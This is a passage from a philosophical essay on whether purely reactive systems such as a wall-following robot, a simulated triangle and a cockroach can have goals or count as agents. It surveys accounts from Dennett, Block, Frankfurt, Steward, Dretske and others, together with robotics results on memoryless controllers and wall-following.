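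The environment made for the wall rule fails in the same way. To predict the triangle's next move from it, an observer has to work out which move is required, and can only do so by applying the turn-when-blocked rule. The goal description is also longer than the rule, because it contains the whole rule plus the random readings and the success signal. The repaired goals of Alexander's blue-minimising robot had the same fault. The theorem guarantees that someone can always write a goal description of this useless kind, but it doesn't guarantee a short one, which is what Dennett asks for.

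McGregor and colleagues largely agree. They suspect that explaining a real agent's behavior by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does would rarely if ever be fruitful. They also see a crucial gap in their framework, which can't rank descriptions and so can't account for Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They think bounded rationality may offer a solution, in which a system is compared only with others that have similarly limited memory or computing power.

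Millhouse (2021) proposes a different test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as showing a given pattern. If the system really shows the pattern, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. This rules out far-fetched interpretations, such as finding a game of chess in the vibrations of a stone, because the program would have to contain the whole game. The test seems to help less with the wall environment, because a program needs only a few lines to translate the triangle's last move and latest reading into "it believes it must go right", even though that interpretation is no use to anyone. A defender of Dennett would therefore need to require both that the interpretation is easy to compute and that the goal improves prediction.

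Any such test may not draw a firm line. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, starts from the fact that data contain a great many patterns. He had argued in 1997 that the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward gave no coherent way of telling which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon in the world, and he sees Dennett's real patterns as a similar proposal. The triangle illustrates the difficulty. "It wants to be at the edge" compresses its path in an empty room a little, which seems to make it a real pattern, but a much better description is hardly more complex.

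Bennett's unity condition is stricter, because the goal must also let observers make predictions they could not otherwise make. The triangle's goal adds no such predictions, so it fails the condition even though the as-if description is perfectly consistent. A chess player built in the Game of Life would meet the condition, at least for observers who can't update trillions of cells.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

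Some writers take the last qualification to suggest that having a goal isn't an objective property. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They mainly criticize a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it pursues the goal optimally. The standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid.

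If the cheese is removed, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. This is the doom environment again, and it is less damaging than it sounds. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the mouse then scores zero on the measure. They reply that no behaviour could score higher, so all behaviours still tie, but a tie at zero reasonably records that knowing the goal doesn't help predict behaviour.

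Their point about how precisely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or only to secure it for later. Each version can fit everything the mouse has done so far. The same is true of the triangle in the empty room, which might want to stay at the edge, keep the way ahead clear or visit all four corners. More tests can distinguish between some of these goals, but an observer can always add a detail that no test has checked.

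Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. The experiment is weak support for such a broad claim. The networks only sorted points into classes, which counts as having a goal only in a weak sense. The experimenters also knew which task each network had been trained on, so there was a correct answer that the classifiers failed to identify. At most, the result shows that inspecting a system's internals can fail to reveal its goal.

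The rest of the paper argues from examples rather than a theorem, and its conclusion goes further than the examples support. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that measuring goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. But a relation can be objective. Although the observer chooses which goal, beliefs and competing rule to compare, how well each then predicts the triangle's moves is a matter of fact.

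Abel, Barreto and colleagues make a more systematic case in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They take four conditions for agency from earlier work in philosophy and biology and argue that each requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

The first condition is a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on the activity. The triangle's boundary could enclose only the figure, or also the program or the experimenter steering it. The second condition is that the system is the source of its own actions. Whether it meets this condition can depend on which variables someone includes in a causal model.

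The third condition is a goal. A standard result about inferring goals from behaviour is that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, much as it is with the doom environment. Researchers therefore need another principle to pick out meaningful goals, such as a preference for simple ones or Dennett's appeal to usefulness.

Their fourth condition, adaptivity, matters most for reactive rules. The triangle changes direction when it meets a wall, so it is adaptive if any change of output in response to input counts. But it always responds the same way to the same reading and last move, so someone who regards the whole policy as one fixed function will say that it never adapts. Much of the disagreement about whether a reactive system could be an agent may come from whether people focus on the fixed rule, and say that the triangle "just follows a rule", or on its changing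 outputs, and see it "responding to walls".

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are philosophical. They define reference frames only informally and leave a proof to future work, although some of their claims draw on earlier theorems. They make a good case that an attribution of agency depends on choices that people often leave unstated. They are less convincing when they call these choices arbitrary. Drawing the boundary around the triangle and the far wall together would be a poor choice for almost any purpose. They also suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be used to select a frame, which would bring their position close to Dennett's.

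None of this distinguishes between two systems that behave alike. Alexander's blue-shooting robot and Wei Dai's version, which predicts the effect of each shot before firing, respond identically to every input. They therefore correspond to the same transducer, and any goal and beliefs that McGregor and colleagues would allow us to attribute to one can also be attributed to the other. Someone who thinks that only Dai's robot wants anything has to appeal to its internal workings or how they originated.

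## The view that agency depends on inner organisation and origin

On the third view, whether a system is an agent can depend on an inner difference like the one between Alexander's robot and Wei Dai's, so observing its behaviour in any number of rooms can't settle the question. Defenders of this view disagree about whether to examine how the mechanism works, what sort of thing contains it, or how it came to be there.

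Philosophers have usually started from human agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "agency" most often means the performance of intentional actions, a usage associated with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Davidson thought that a creature without language lacks the mental states that such actions require, which would exclude all nonhuman animals. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Several philosophers have tried to give such an account since the late 1970s.

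A robot and a cockroach can be used to compare their accounts. The robot is small and wheeled, and its whole program is the turn-when-blocked rule. The cockroach runs along a skirting board with one antenna against it. The comparison assumes that the cockroach is purely reactive too, and that its turns follow a fixed rule linking antenna to legs. Real cockroaches may not work like this, but the assumption makes it as hard as possible to argue that the animal is an agent.

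### A machine with every reply on a list

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that can converse sensibly for an hour without any intelligence of its own. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". Only a finite number of conversations are short enough to type in an hour, and an enormous team of programmers records every one in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

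He extends the argument from typing to behaviour in general. A creature could be just as intelligent if its senses distinguished only finitely many inputs, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of inputs and load the list into a robot. For a small version of this, suppose that a second triangle uses a map and a memory to plan its way to the magenta balloon, and that each of its readings is either "free" or "wall". There are 131,070 possible sequences of one to sixteen readings. A table with an entry for each could reproduce all the planner's responses to them without having a map or the aim of reaching the balloon.

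Block rejects the objection that every machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and problem-solving, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if the parents did a great deal to produce it. But somebody thought of each reply on the list, so if the machine makes a clever pun, the programmers can say which of their colleagues came up with it. Block compares this to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so that none of the brilliance is his own.

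Block's reason for crediting the programmers doesn't apply to AlphaGo, because nobody at DeepMind thought of the policy network's individual moves. The network may still not be intelligent by Block's standard, since he also requires a certain "richness" of information processing, which he admits he cannot define. He claims only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, so Martians with minds very different from ours could still be intelligent.

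*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but locates the evidence in its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. If that is right, the example no longer shows that two systems could behave alike but differ in intelligence. However, the reply would need some way to tell the machine's conversation from Aunt Bertha's, and Block allows the programmers to match exactly what she would say.

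The wall-following robot resembles Block's conversation machine because it only repeats a programmer's idea of turning right. The cockroach has no programmer whose thinking it could repeat, but a fixed rule from antenna to legs is no richer than the robot's program. Neither is likely to be intelligent by Block's standard. However, Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and a creature might do things for itself without either.

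### Movement under the creature's own guidance

Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) is about how to explain the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him", as quoted in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*. Davidson's answer was that actions involve intentions, or reasons that justify them. Frankfurt objects that the same contrast exists in spiders. A spider's legs move when it walks, and they might move in much the same way if a boy pulled them with strings, but the spider does something only in the first case. Since spiders presumably lack people's higher faculties, those faculties can't explain the contrast.

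For Frankfurt, a movement is purposive when some mechanism would correct it if anything interfered, and it is an action when this guidance is the creature's own. The mechanism doesn't have to intervene. Someone coasting downhill in a car may not touch the controls for a while, but is still driving because they would steer if the car drifted. The widening and narrowing of a person's pupils is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the walking spider as directly controlling its legs, in movements that have a purpose for the spider itself.

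The boy with the strings is in the same position as the experimenter who steers the triangle by hand. The experimenter can make the triangle trace exactly the path that the turn-when-blocked rule would produce, but the triangle is then being moved rather than moving itself.

The cockroach easily passes Frankfurt's test. It corrects its course when the wall bends, and it needs no plan or intention to do so. The robot also corrects its course. If someone turns it to face a wall, it keeps turning until the way is clear. It is harder to say whether this guidance belongs to the robot or only to a mechanism inside it, as the guidance of the pupils belongs to a mechanism inside a person. A person is much more than that mechanism, but this robot is little more than its turning mechanism, so there is hardly anything else for the guidance to belong to.

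The lecture suggests, citing research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross, that some spiders may have intentions. If so, Frankfurt would need a simpler animal for his example, and the intuition that that animal is doing something might be weaker.

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, is more explicit that the behaviour must belong to a whole organism. For Burge, primitive agency is coordinated, functional behaviour that comes from the organism's central behavioural capacities and not just from one of its subsystems. The organism does not have to represent anything. Burge even counts the swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled creature that moves by beating its cilia in a coordinated way. The cockroach's running therefore counts too, since it involves the whole animal, even though the rule is simple. The robot also moves as a whole, but it isn't an organism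 with needs that its movement serves.

The weak point in Burge's account is the word "central". In the doctoral thesis *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) considers whether the word could mean the nucleus of a cell or a central nervous system, and concludes that no evidence could refute Burge's account, which makes it trivial. Requiring a central nervous system would also exclude the paramecium, which has none. The problem also affects the cockroach. If a short loop of nerves between the antenna and the legs produced each turn, Burge would need a principled way to say whether the turn came from the animal or from a subsystem.

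Pollon calls basic agency *utopic behaviour*. He defines it as movement towards the best overall place for the organism, given several features of its surroundings that matter to its needs and often compete. He develops the idea from simple organisms such as the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* and the water flea *Daphnia*. The wall-following robot fails this test because it senses only obstacles and has nothing to trade off. The cockroach passes if it balances the wall against other features, such as light and food. An experimenter could check whether it does. A cockroach that passes could still be purely reactive, since a fixed rule can weigh several readings that arrive together.

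### Animals that settle what their bodies do

Wittgenstein remarked that we say the cock calls the hens by crowing, and asked whether the aspect isn't completely altered if we imagine that the crowing sets the hens in motion by some kind of physical causation. Orseau and colleagues use almost the same language about the triangle's "agency aspect". In Steward's view (*Animal Agency*, 2009), when we come to see the hens this way, we lose the idea that they were moving their own bodies. The change can't be that we stop crediting the hens with a belief that the cock wants them to come over, because few people credited them with one in the first place.

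Steward describes the ordinary concept of an agent by four marks:

1. An agent can move its body, or at least some parts of it.
2. It is a centre of some form of subjectivity.
3. It has at least rudimentary mental states, such as trying, wanting or perceiving.
4. It *settles* certain matters about how its body moves, which means that nothing beforehand made those movements necessary.

Instinct may determine that a hen looks for food, but we suppose that the hen decides where exactly to look.

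Steward cites a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues to show how early people acquire such a concept. Twelve-month-old infants watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large one. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer at the same jump than at a new, straight approach, apparently because the jump no longer made sense as a way of reaching the large circle. Children of that age can't yet attribute beliefs, so they seem to interpret a detour in terms of a goal without assuming that the mover has beliefs. The experiment concerns how people perceive agency. The circles themselves were only shapes on a screen, and Steward treats such cues as evidence of agency, not as criteria for it.

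The cues can mislead. A paramecium may look like an agent under a microscope, but Steward argues that no role remains for "a paramecium-self" once we find out that a few simple equations govern its movement. Burge reaches the opposite verdict. Steward's position is also close to the eliminative view for simple systems, because if a rule really fixes every movement, the creature or machine that moves has nothing left to settle.

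The robot is therefore not an agent on this account, though Steward sees nothing in the concept of agency that excludes a sufficiently flexible artificial system. The cockroach is a less clear case. If the rule fixes every detail of its movement, then, like the paramecium, it is not an agent. But a rule that only determines which way it turns at an obstacle leaves a great deal open, including how fast it runs, when it stops and when it leaves the wall. Steward leaves the status of insects undecided, and observes that a moth flying repeatedly into a light gives a much weaker impression of agency. *Why people are atypical agents* argues, by contrast, that simple feedback-governed systems such as insects are the best examples of agents, and that people count only by extension, as countries and corporations do.

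Steward's treatment of the paramecium raises the question of why the same could not happen to sheep or people, whose bodies also run on chemistry. Steward rejects the assumption that lower-level explanations always replace higher ones, and expects real action to become more common as organisms become more complex. That is plausible, but Steward does not say where the change occurs or try to prove that any animal is an agent. The fourth mark also can't be sufficient by itself. If a robot tossed a coin at every wall, nothing beforehand would make its turns necessary, but the coin rather than the robot would settle which way it turned.

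### Bodies that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde place more weight on what kind of system is moving than on whether a rule fixes its movement. They ask whether a Khepera, a small laboratory robot, is an agent just because it can move around an arena, and they answer by setting three conditions for agency.

The first is *individuality*. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer. A table, pen, computer and lamp form a single "workplace" only because of our interests. A robot's parts are mechanically joined, but they form a functioning unit only because a designer or observer finds their joint performance useful. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people accord an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing owns its identity. If every agent needed an observer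 to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

This also gives them an answer to Abel and colleagues, who hold that someone has to choose where a system's boundary lies. An organism continually rebuilds the membrane or skin that separates it from its surroundings, so this boundary would exist without observers, even though they can draw other boundaries.

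The second condition is *interactional asymmetry*, meaning that the agent is the source of its activity. The agent doesn't have to supply most of the energy; a gliding bird gets nearly all of its energy from the wind but still steers itself with slight movements of its wings. The system as a whole has to drive the activity, so a response that a stimulus triggers in an isolated module doesn't qualify, even though it starts inside the body.

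The third condition, *normativity*, is that the agent regulates its activity according to norms, so that the activity can go well or badly for it. A model in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) separates establishing a norm from following it. A minimal chemical metabolism establishes the norm because it can continue only under some conditions. Another mechanism follows the norm by moving the system up chemical gradients.

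Together these conditions define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and so helps sustain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues think that even very simple protocells can meet this definition, and they don't restrict it to living things.

The robot fails the first and third conditions. If it drifts away from the wall, its owner may be annoyed, but nothing has gone wrong for the robot. A robot that followed the wall to a charging point would come a little closer to meeting them, since its movement would help keep it running. But people would still have to build it and replace its worn parts.

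The cockroach builds and maintains its own body, and staying by the wall can help it survive, for example by making it harder to catch. Its fixed rule doesn't disqualify it, because climbing a gradient can be as simple as following a wall. On this account, as on Frankfurt's and Burge's, a purely reactive animal can be an agent. But if a local reflex turns the cockroach in the same way whether it is hungry, frightened or exhausted, the turn may happen in an agent without being one of its actions.

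### Why the mover has this rule

None of these accounts makes much use of the rule's history. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* makes something happen now, while a *structuring cause* explains why the system is such that the trigger has this effect. Suppose someone wires a bomb to a car's ignition, and the bomb goes off when the driver turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. Wiring the bomb to the ignition is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key set off the bomb.

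When the triangle turns right, the wall ahead is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led to a program in which walls produce right turns. This cause can involve a goal even if the program itself contains none. A programmer might have written the rule because they wanted the triangle to stop running into walls. Or a computer might have produced the rule by picking at random from all the devices that Orseau and colleagues' table allows. The triangle would move identically in both cases, but a goal explains the rule only in the first case.

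This undermines the third step of the eliminative argument, the claim that once a rule fixes every action, adding a goal explains nothing further. The rule determines what the triangle does at a wall, but it doesn't explain why the triangle has this rule instead of another. An eliminativist can accept this and still ask whose goal explains why the triangle has the rule.

### Rules that come from goals

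Programmers can do this deliberately and even automatically. Leslie Pack Kaelbling's *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (1988) presented Gapps, a language for programming robots that have no time to plan while they act. The programmer writes down a goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and a compiler turns these into a circuit. The circuit consists of conditions paired with actions, and it carries out the action for the first condition that is true. It has no memory. Any memory is in a separate component that handles perception, so the robot as a whole is reactive if that component stores nothing.

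Gapps has goals of achievement (make something true), maintenance (keep it true) and execution (do this). Goals can also be ranked by priority. When no action serves all of them, the circuit drops the lowest-ranked goal and tries again. In one of Kaelbling's examples, a robot has to avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and avoid bothering people, in that order of priority. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get into position to push it without hitting a wall, so it drops the last goal and asks someone to move the block.

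The same method can produce the turn-when-blocked rule. Suppose a programmer gives the triangle two goals, of which the first matters more:

```
goals:
    1. maintain: not crashed
    2. do:       step ahead

actions that serve both goals:    step ahead, if the cell ahead is free
actions that serve goal 1 only:   turn right, turn left

compiled circuit:
    if the cell ahead is free:  step ahead
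    otherwise:                  turn right
```

At a wall, turning left or right keeps the triangle from crashing. Since any suitable action will do, the Gapps compiler tests the conditions in an arbitrary order, and here it puts the right turn first. If the rule arose this way, the goal explains why the triangle turns, but the choice of right over left serves no purpose.

All the reasoning about goals takes place before the robot starts. Kaelbling stresses that at run time the system simply executes the first action whose condition holds. The finished circuit could therefore match, part for part, one that somebody wired up with no goal in mind. Finding no goal in the triangle's program shows that no goal is at work in it now, but not whether a goal shaped it.

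Nilsson's *teleo-reactive programs*, which direct a robot towards a goal while it reacts to changes, keep a trace of the goal in the finished rules. In Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), the programmer works backwards. The first line states the goal, and its action is to do nothing. The next line gives a condition under which some action will normally bring the goal about, and so on down the list. A program for driving to a chosen place has three lines:

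```
if at the place:        do nothing
if facing the place:    move ahead
otherwise:              turn
```

The robot always carries out the first line whose condition is true. Turning usually leads to facing the place, and moving ahead usually leads to being there. If every line leads to a higher one in this way, and at least one condition is always true, the robot will reach the goal as long as its sensing and movement don't fail. If someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, it will carry on from there. Nilsson reports that such programs made a real robot, with sixteen infrared and sixteen sonar sensors, follow walls and corridors. It kept going despite occasional extreme sensor errors and people's deliberate attempts to confuse it.

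A wall-following program of this kind may also consult a stored model of the surroundings, so it doesn't have to be strictly reactive. But the three-line program is reactive as long as the robot can sense its position and heading, and it contains a target much as a thermostat does. The turn-when-blocked rule has no line that refers to finishing the triangle. An observer who reads both programs therefore has more reason to attribute a goal to the three-line program, although both are short and neither involves planning.

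### Whether a device can inherit its designer's goal

Some researchers build this history into the definition of an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. Once a reflex has evolved, it seems to fail this test, because it responds the same way whatever the results. When a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, one of the researchers replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, the reflex reflects evolution's agency, just as a thermostat's agency comes from the people who designed it.

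By this reasoning, the compiled robot has inherited agency, because if turning right at a wall damaged the wheels, the programmer would change the reduction rules and the compiler would produce a different circuit. A robot whose rule came from a random draw has not inherited agency, even if its circuit is identical. The cockroach has inherited agency if its ancestors would have evolved differently where walls were dangerous.

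The main objection is that a device does not have a goal just because its designer does. If someone sets an alarm clock to catch a train, the clock does not want to catch the train. Alexander made the same complaint about his robot. The objection seems right about the wall-following robot. Its designer's aim explains why it turns, but it would keep turning even if the designer changed their mind.

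Defenders of inherited agency can best answer by conceding this and being more careful about what inherits agency from what. The reply about reflexes already distinguishes such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt to a new environment without further evolution or redesign. On this reading, the agent is the larger process that produced the rule, and the device is one of its products. Calling the device an agent is then shorthand for a fact about its history, namely that its rule depends on what the rule achieves. This fact distinguishes the compiled robot from the random one, but it doesn't give the compiled robot a goal of its own.

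The objection has less force against the cockroach because natural selection, unlike a designer, has no goal of its own. If the cockroach's wall-following serves an end, that end can hardly belong to anything but the cockroach. Barandiaran and colleagues' account supports this point, since it finds a norm in the animal's own need to stay alive. Wall-followers that researchers evolve in simulation are an awkward intermediate case, because they arise through selection but a person chooses the score that selection favours.

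Dretske would not accept this defence of the cockroach. He thought selection explains why a population contains animals with a certain wiring, but not why any individual has that wiring. Similarly, a choir's policy of admitting only people who can read music explains why all its members can read music, but not how any of them learned to. Dretske argued that an individual acts for its own reasons only if learning in its own lifetime has connected an inner state to the movement because of what that state indicates.

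### Whether the mover has to learn

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) develops a similar idea into a general condition. He argues that agency requires control, and that a system has control only if it owns the mechanism that produces its behaviour. On his account, a system comes to own this mechanism by acting on the world and learning what succeeds. He accepts that people are therefore not agents at birth. His notion of agency is otherwise undemanding, since it doesn't require consciousness, intentions or reasons.

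His example is an artificial learner, the projective simulation model. Its network passes from inputs to outputs with certain probabilities, and a learning rule changes these probabilities to reward success. In the "invasion game", an attacker shows a left or right arrow and then moves one step, and the model has to block it by moving to the same point. At first the model has no information about what the arrows mean. As it learns, its designers determine less and less of what it does, which Räz describes as a gradual handover of control.

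In the simplest version of the game, successful learning may leave little more than a table with two entries: go left after one arrow and right after the other. This reactive policy is as simple as any wall-following rule, but on Räz's view it can still belong to the learner because of how the learner acquired it. If so, when a wall-following robot has learned the turn-when-blocked rule by trial and error, its turns would be more its own than those of a cockroach born with the same rule. Barandiaran and colleagues would rank the cockroach above the robot.

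Räz's condition is hard to apply to copies. Suppose that an engineer copies the trained robot's table into a thousand new robots, none of which has ever learned anything. They work as the original does, and their rule exists because it succeeded in the original. Yet on a strict reading, only the original has control. One could say that the copies inherit it, but that would bring back the objection about designers and devices. The condition also seems too strict for newborn animals. A spiderling that walks without having learned to is surely doing something that it would not be doing if a boy were pulling its legs with strings.

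Learning may also not be enough for agency. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing out of habit when it no longer wants the food. Experimenters therefore make an outcome worthless and see whether the animal stops working for it.

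## What rules without memory can and cannot do

People who doubt that a robot or an animal is merely reacting usually point to something it does that seems too clever for a reflex. The strength of this argument depends on how much a reactive policy can do. Experiments with robots suggest that it can do more than most observers would guess, and results about mazes show where it must fail.

### A robot that changes its own inputs

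A reactive robot stores nothing about what it has sensed, but each movement changes what it will sense next. Nolfi (2002) argues in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* that this lets reactive agents solve fairly complex tasks without any internal state. In one experiment, a Khepera robot had to find a cylinder in a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres and stay close to it. The robot had eight infrared sensors, which respond to nearby surfaces, and two motors, one for each wheel.

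To an observer, the task seems to have three parts. The robot has to explore until it meets something, work out whether this is a wall or the cylinder, and then move away from the wall or stay near the cylinder. The second part looks hard because the sensor readings near a wall and near a cylinder largely overlap, as Nolfi reports in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*. Nolfi used an evolutionary procedure to find a solution. It varied the controller's settings at random and kept or discarded the changes according to how long the robot spent near the cylinder.

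In every run of the experiment, the evolved robots moved away from walls but rocked back and forth or from side to side next to the cylinder. Roughly, they followed four rules:

```
if the front sensors are active:    move back
if the right sensors are active:    turn left
if the left sensors are active:     turn right
if no sensors are active:           move forward
```

The rules don't distinguish walls from cylinders, but the robot behaves differently near each because a turn has a different effect on the next sensor reading. Near the cylinder, a left turn puts the robot where its sensors trigger a right turn, which leads to another left turn, so the robot stays where it is. Near a wall, a left turn produces a reading that triggers another left turn, and this repeats until the way ahead is clear and the robot drives off.

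Nolfi calls the robot's behaviour at the cylinder a *behavioural attractor*, a cycle of movements that keeps it near the object. He stresses in *Evolving Emergent Behaviours* that the robot does not first identify the object and then decide how to respond. Its sensors connect directly to its motors, with nothing in between that could register that the object is a cylinder. As with the heap-forming Didabots, no part of the mechanism matches the observer's description of the task.

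But the four rules don't fully describe the robot either. They leave out how sharply it turns for a given reading, and small differences in turning add up over many steps and can prevent the attractor from forming. Two robots could both fit the rules as worded above, and only one of them might stay with the cylinder. The complete rule is the set of connection weights. Nolfi thinks that even an observer with a complete description of the robot's body, control rules and surroundings could hardly predict its behaviour before watching it. This must be a claim about what people can foresee by reading the description, since a good enough simulation could work out the behaviour. But someone who says that the robot wants to be near the cylinder can predict where it will end up without knowing any of the weights.

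A robot can also avoid ambiguous readings by moving to places where the readings are clearer. Behaving in a regular way can make a reading more informative. For example, if a robot leaves the wall only at doorways, a reading of "no wall nearby" means that it has just passed a doorway.

Even a task with several stages may not need memory. In *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, Nolfi (1996) evolved controllers for a Khepera robot that had to pick up one of five cylinders, carry it to a wall and drop it outside the arena. The robot should approach cylinders and avoid walls when its gripper is empty, and do the opposite when its gripper is full. It doesn't need to remember which stage it has reached, because a sensor in the gripper detects whether it is holding anything.

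Nolfi compared five kinds of neural network on this task. One of them fed some of its outputs back in as inputs, so it could store information about the past. The network that performed best had two alternative modules for each motor output and no such feedback. The current sensor readings determined which module took control. Nolfi found no correspondence between the modules and the behaviours an observer might expect them to handle, such as approaching and avoiding.

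### When different situations look alike

A reactive policy has difficulty when two situations produce the same reading but call for different actions. Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, followed up Nolfi's work with simulated agents that had to sort objects. They found that agents could cope with ambiguity with or without memory. Those with memory relied on it, while the reactive ones used their environment as an external memory.

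In *Evolutionary Learning Outperforms Reinforcement Learning on Non-Markovian Tasks*, De Croon, van Dartel and Postma measured how much ambiguity lowers performance. In their task, an object falls through a grid 20 columns wide and 10 rows high, drifting two columns sideways at every step, while the agent moves along the bottom row. When the object lands, the agent should be under it if it is two cells wide and away from it if it is four cells wide. The agent has four sensors in a row, and each detects only whether part of the object is somewhere in the column above it.

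Some readings reveal the object's size. Three active sensors, for instance, can only mean a large object. But at 90% of the possible object positions, either size could produce the reading. An agent that moved at random would be right half the time, while the best memoryless policy that de Croon and colleagues found was right 88.75% of the time.

De Croon and colleagues then disabled some of the sensors. With only two neighbouring sensors working, no single reading is enough to determine the object's size, but the best policy was still right 72.5% of the time. With one sensor, the best result was 60% or 61.25%, depending on which sensor it was. They tried every possible deterministic policy in both cases, so these figures are upper limits for such policies.

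An agent without memory can do better than chance even when no single reading gives any information about an object's size. Suppose that a sensor is under the left edge of an object, and that the agent then moves two columns to the right relative to it. The sensor is now clear of a small object but still under a large one. Neither reading reveals the size by itself, because each also occurs with the other kind of object at other positions. But the two readings can trigger different moves, so the agent's position comes to depend on the size and holds the information that the agent can't store internally.

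De Croon and colleagues also found that a response to a single reading has hardly any value on its own. Two sensors give four possible readings, and with 21 possible moves for each reading there are 194,481 policies. Whichever response was fixed for a given reading, the average success rate across policies was close to 50%. A policy that combined the individually best responses was right only 51.25% of the time, although another policy with the same sensors reached 77.5%. Examining the table's entries one at a time therefore won't reveal the aim of catching small objects, because the table's success depends on how its entries work together as the object falls.

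The agent's performance depends on more than the share of ambiguous positions. Two sensor arrangements each left 95% of positions ambiguous, but the best policy was right 85% of the time with one and 77.5% with the other.

A lack of memory also matters more when a robot's senses are poor. Still, in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues built robots that gather in one place even though they have no memory and only one sensor each, which detects whether another robot is directly ahead. The whole rule is to turn on the spot if the sensor detects a robot and otherwise to drive backwards in a circle. In 30 trials with 40 real robots, 98.6% of the robots ended up in a single cluster.

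But Gauci and colleagues also proved that if the sensor has a limited range, no memoryless rule can guarantee this, even if the robots start out in a chain, each within range of the next. For example, a rule might make a robot turn on the spot until it detects another one and then drive towards it. In a chain of three, the middle robot may detect the third before it detects the first, and drive away towards it. The first robot then has no other robot in range and turns on the spot forever. Without memory, it can't use the fact that it had a neighbour a moment ago.

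### A wall rule that nearly matches the best possible explorer

*Where Wall-Following Works* (Fox, 2013) compared a simple wall-following rule with full Bayesian utility maximisation as ways for a robot to choose its moves while mapping an unknown place. Under the second method, the robot works out which moves would teach it the most. If a reactive rule can map a place well, an observer may not be able to tell it from careful calculation.

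Fox generated the environments with *Ising models*, which physicists first used to describe magnets. Here each cell of a grid is either wall (x = +1) or free (x = −1), and the probability of a whole layout depends on how well neighbouring cells match. In the standard form,

P(layout) ∝ exp(J Σ xᵢxⱼ + h Σ xᵢ),

where the first sum covers all pairs of neighbouring cells and the second covers all cells. A larger J makes it more likely that wall cells are next to other wall cells, and h controls how much of the grid is wall. Fox included settings that model the mazes typically used in robotics.

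A Bayesian explorer assigns a probability to every layout consistent with what it has sensed so far. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy, H = −Σ P log P, which is zero when only one layout remains possible. For each possible move, it calculates the average uncertainty that would remain, weighting each possible reading by its probability. To choose optimally, it also has to account for the moves that could follow. Even a hundred unknown cells allow 2^100 layouts, or about 10^30, so an exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. A wall-following rule only requires checking a few neighbouring cells.

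Fox found that in this class of environments the wall-following rule tends to approximate the optimal choice of actions with far less computation. When a simple rule would do about as well as optimising, near-optimal behaviour is not evidence that the robot is optimising, and is at most a reason to doubt that it is wandering at random.

In such mazes, "it wants to complete its map" would predict the wall-follower's moves fairly well, although nothing in the rule refers to a map. The description predicts well because the walls happen to lead the robot to places where it has something to learn. Outside the class of environments Fox studied, the rule and the calculation may well produce different moves.

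### Following a wall out of a maze

The hand-on-wall rule is the best-known example of a reactive policy that makes a walker seem to have a destination. Pololu's *Left Hand on the Wall*, a guide for builders of maze robots, explains that in a maze without loops the hand eventually travels along every length of wall exactly once, so the walker passes any treasure and returns to the entrance.

If all the walls of a maze join up, their surfaces form one continuous line. Each stretch of this line has exactly one stretch before it and one after it, so a mover that keeps its left hand on the wall can't get caught in a smaller loop that leaves out part of the line. Since the exit is a gap in the wall, the mover must eventually reach it.

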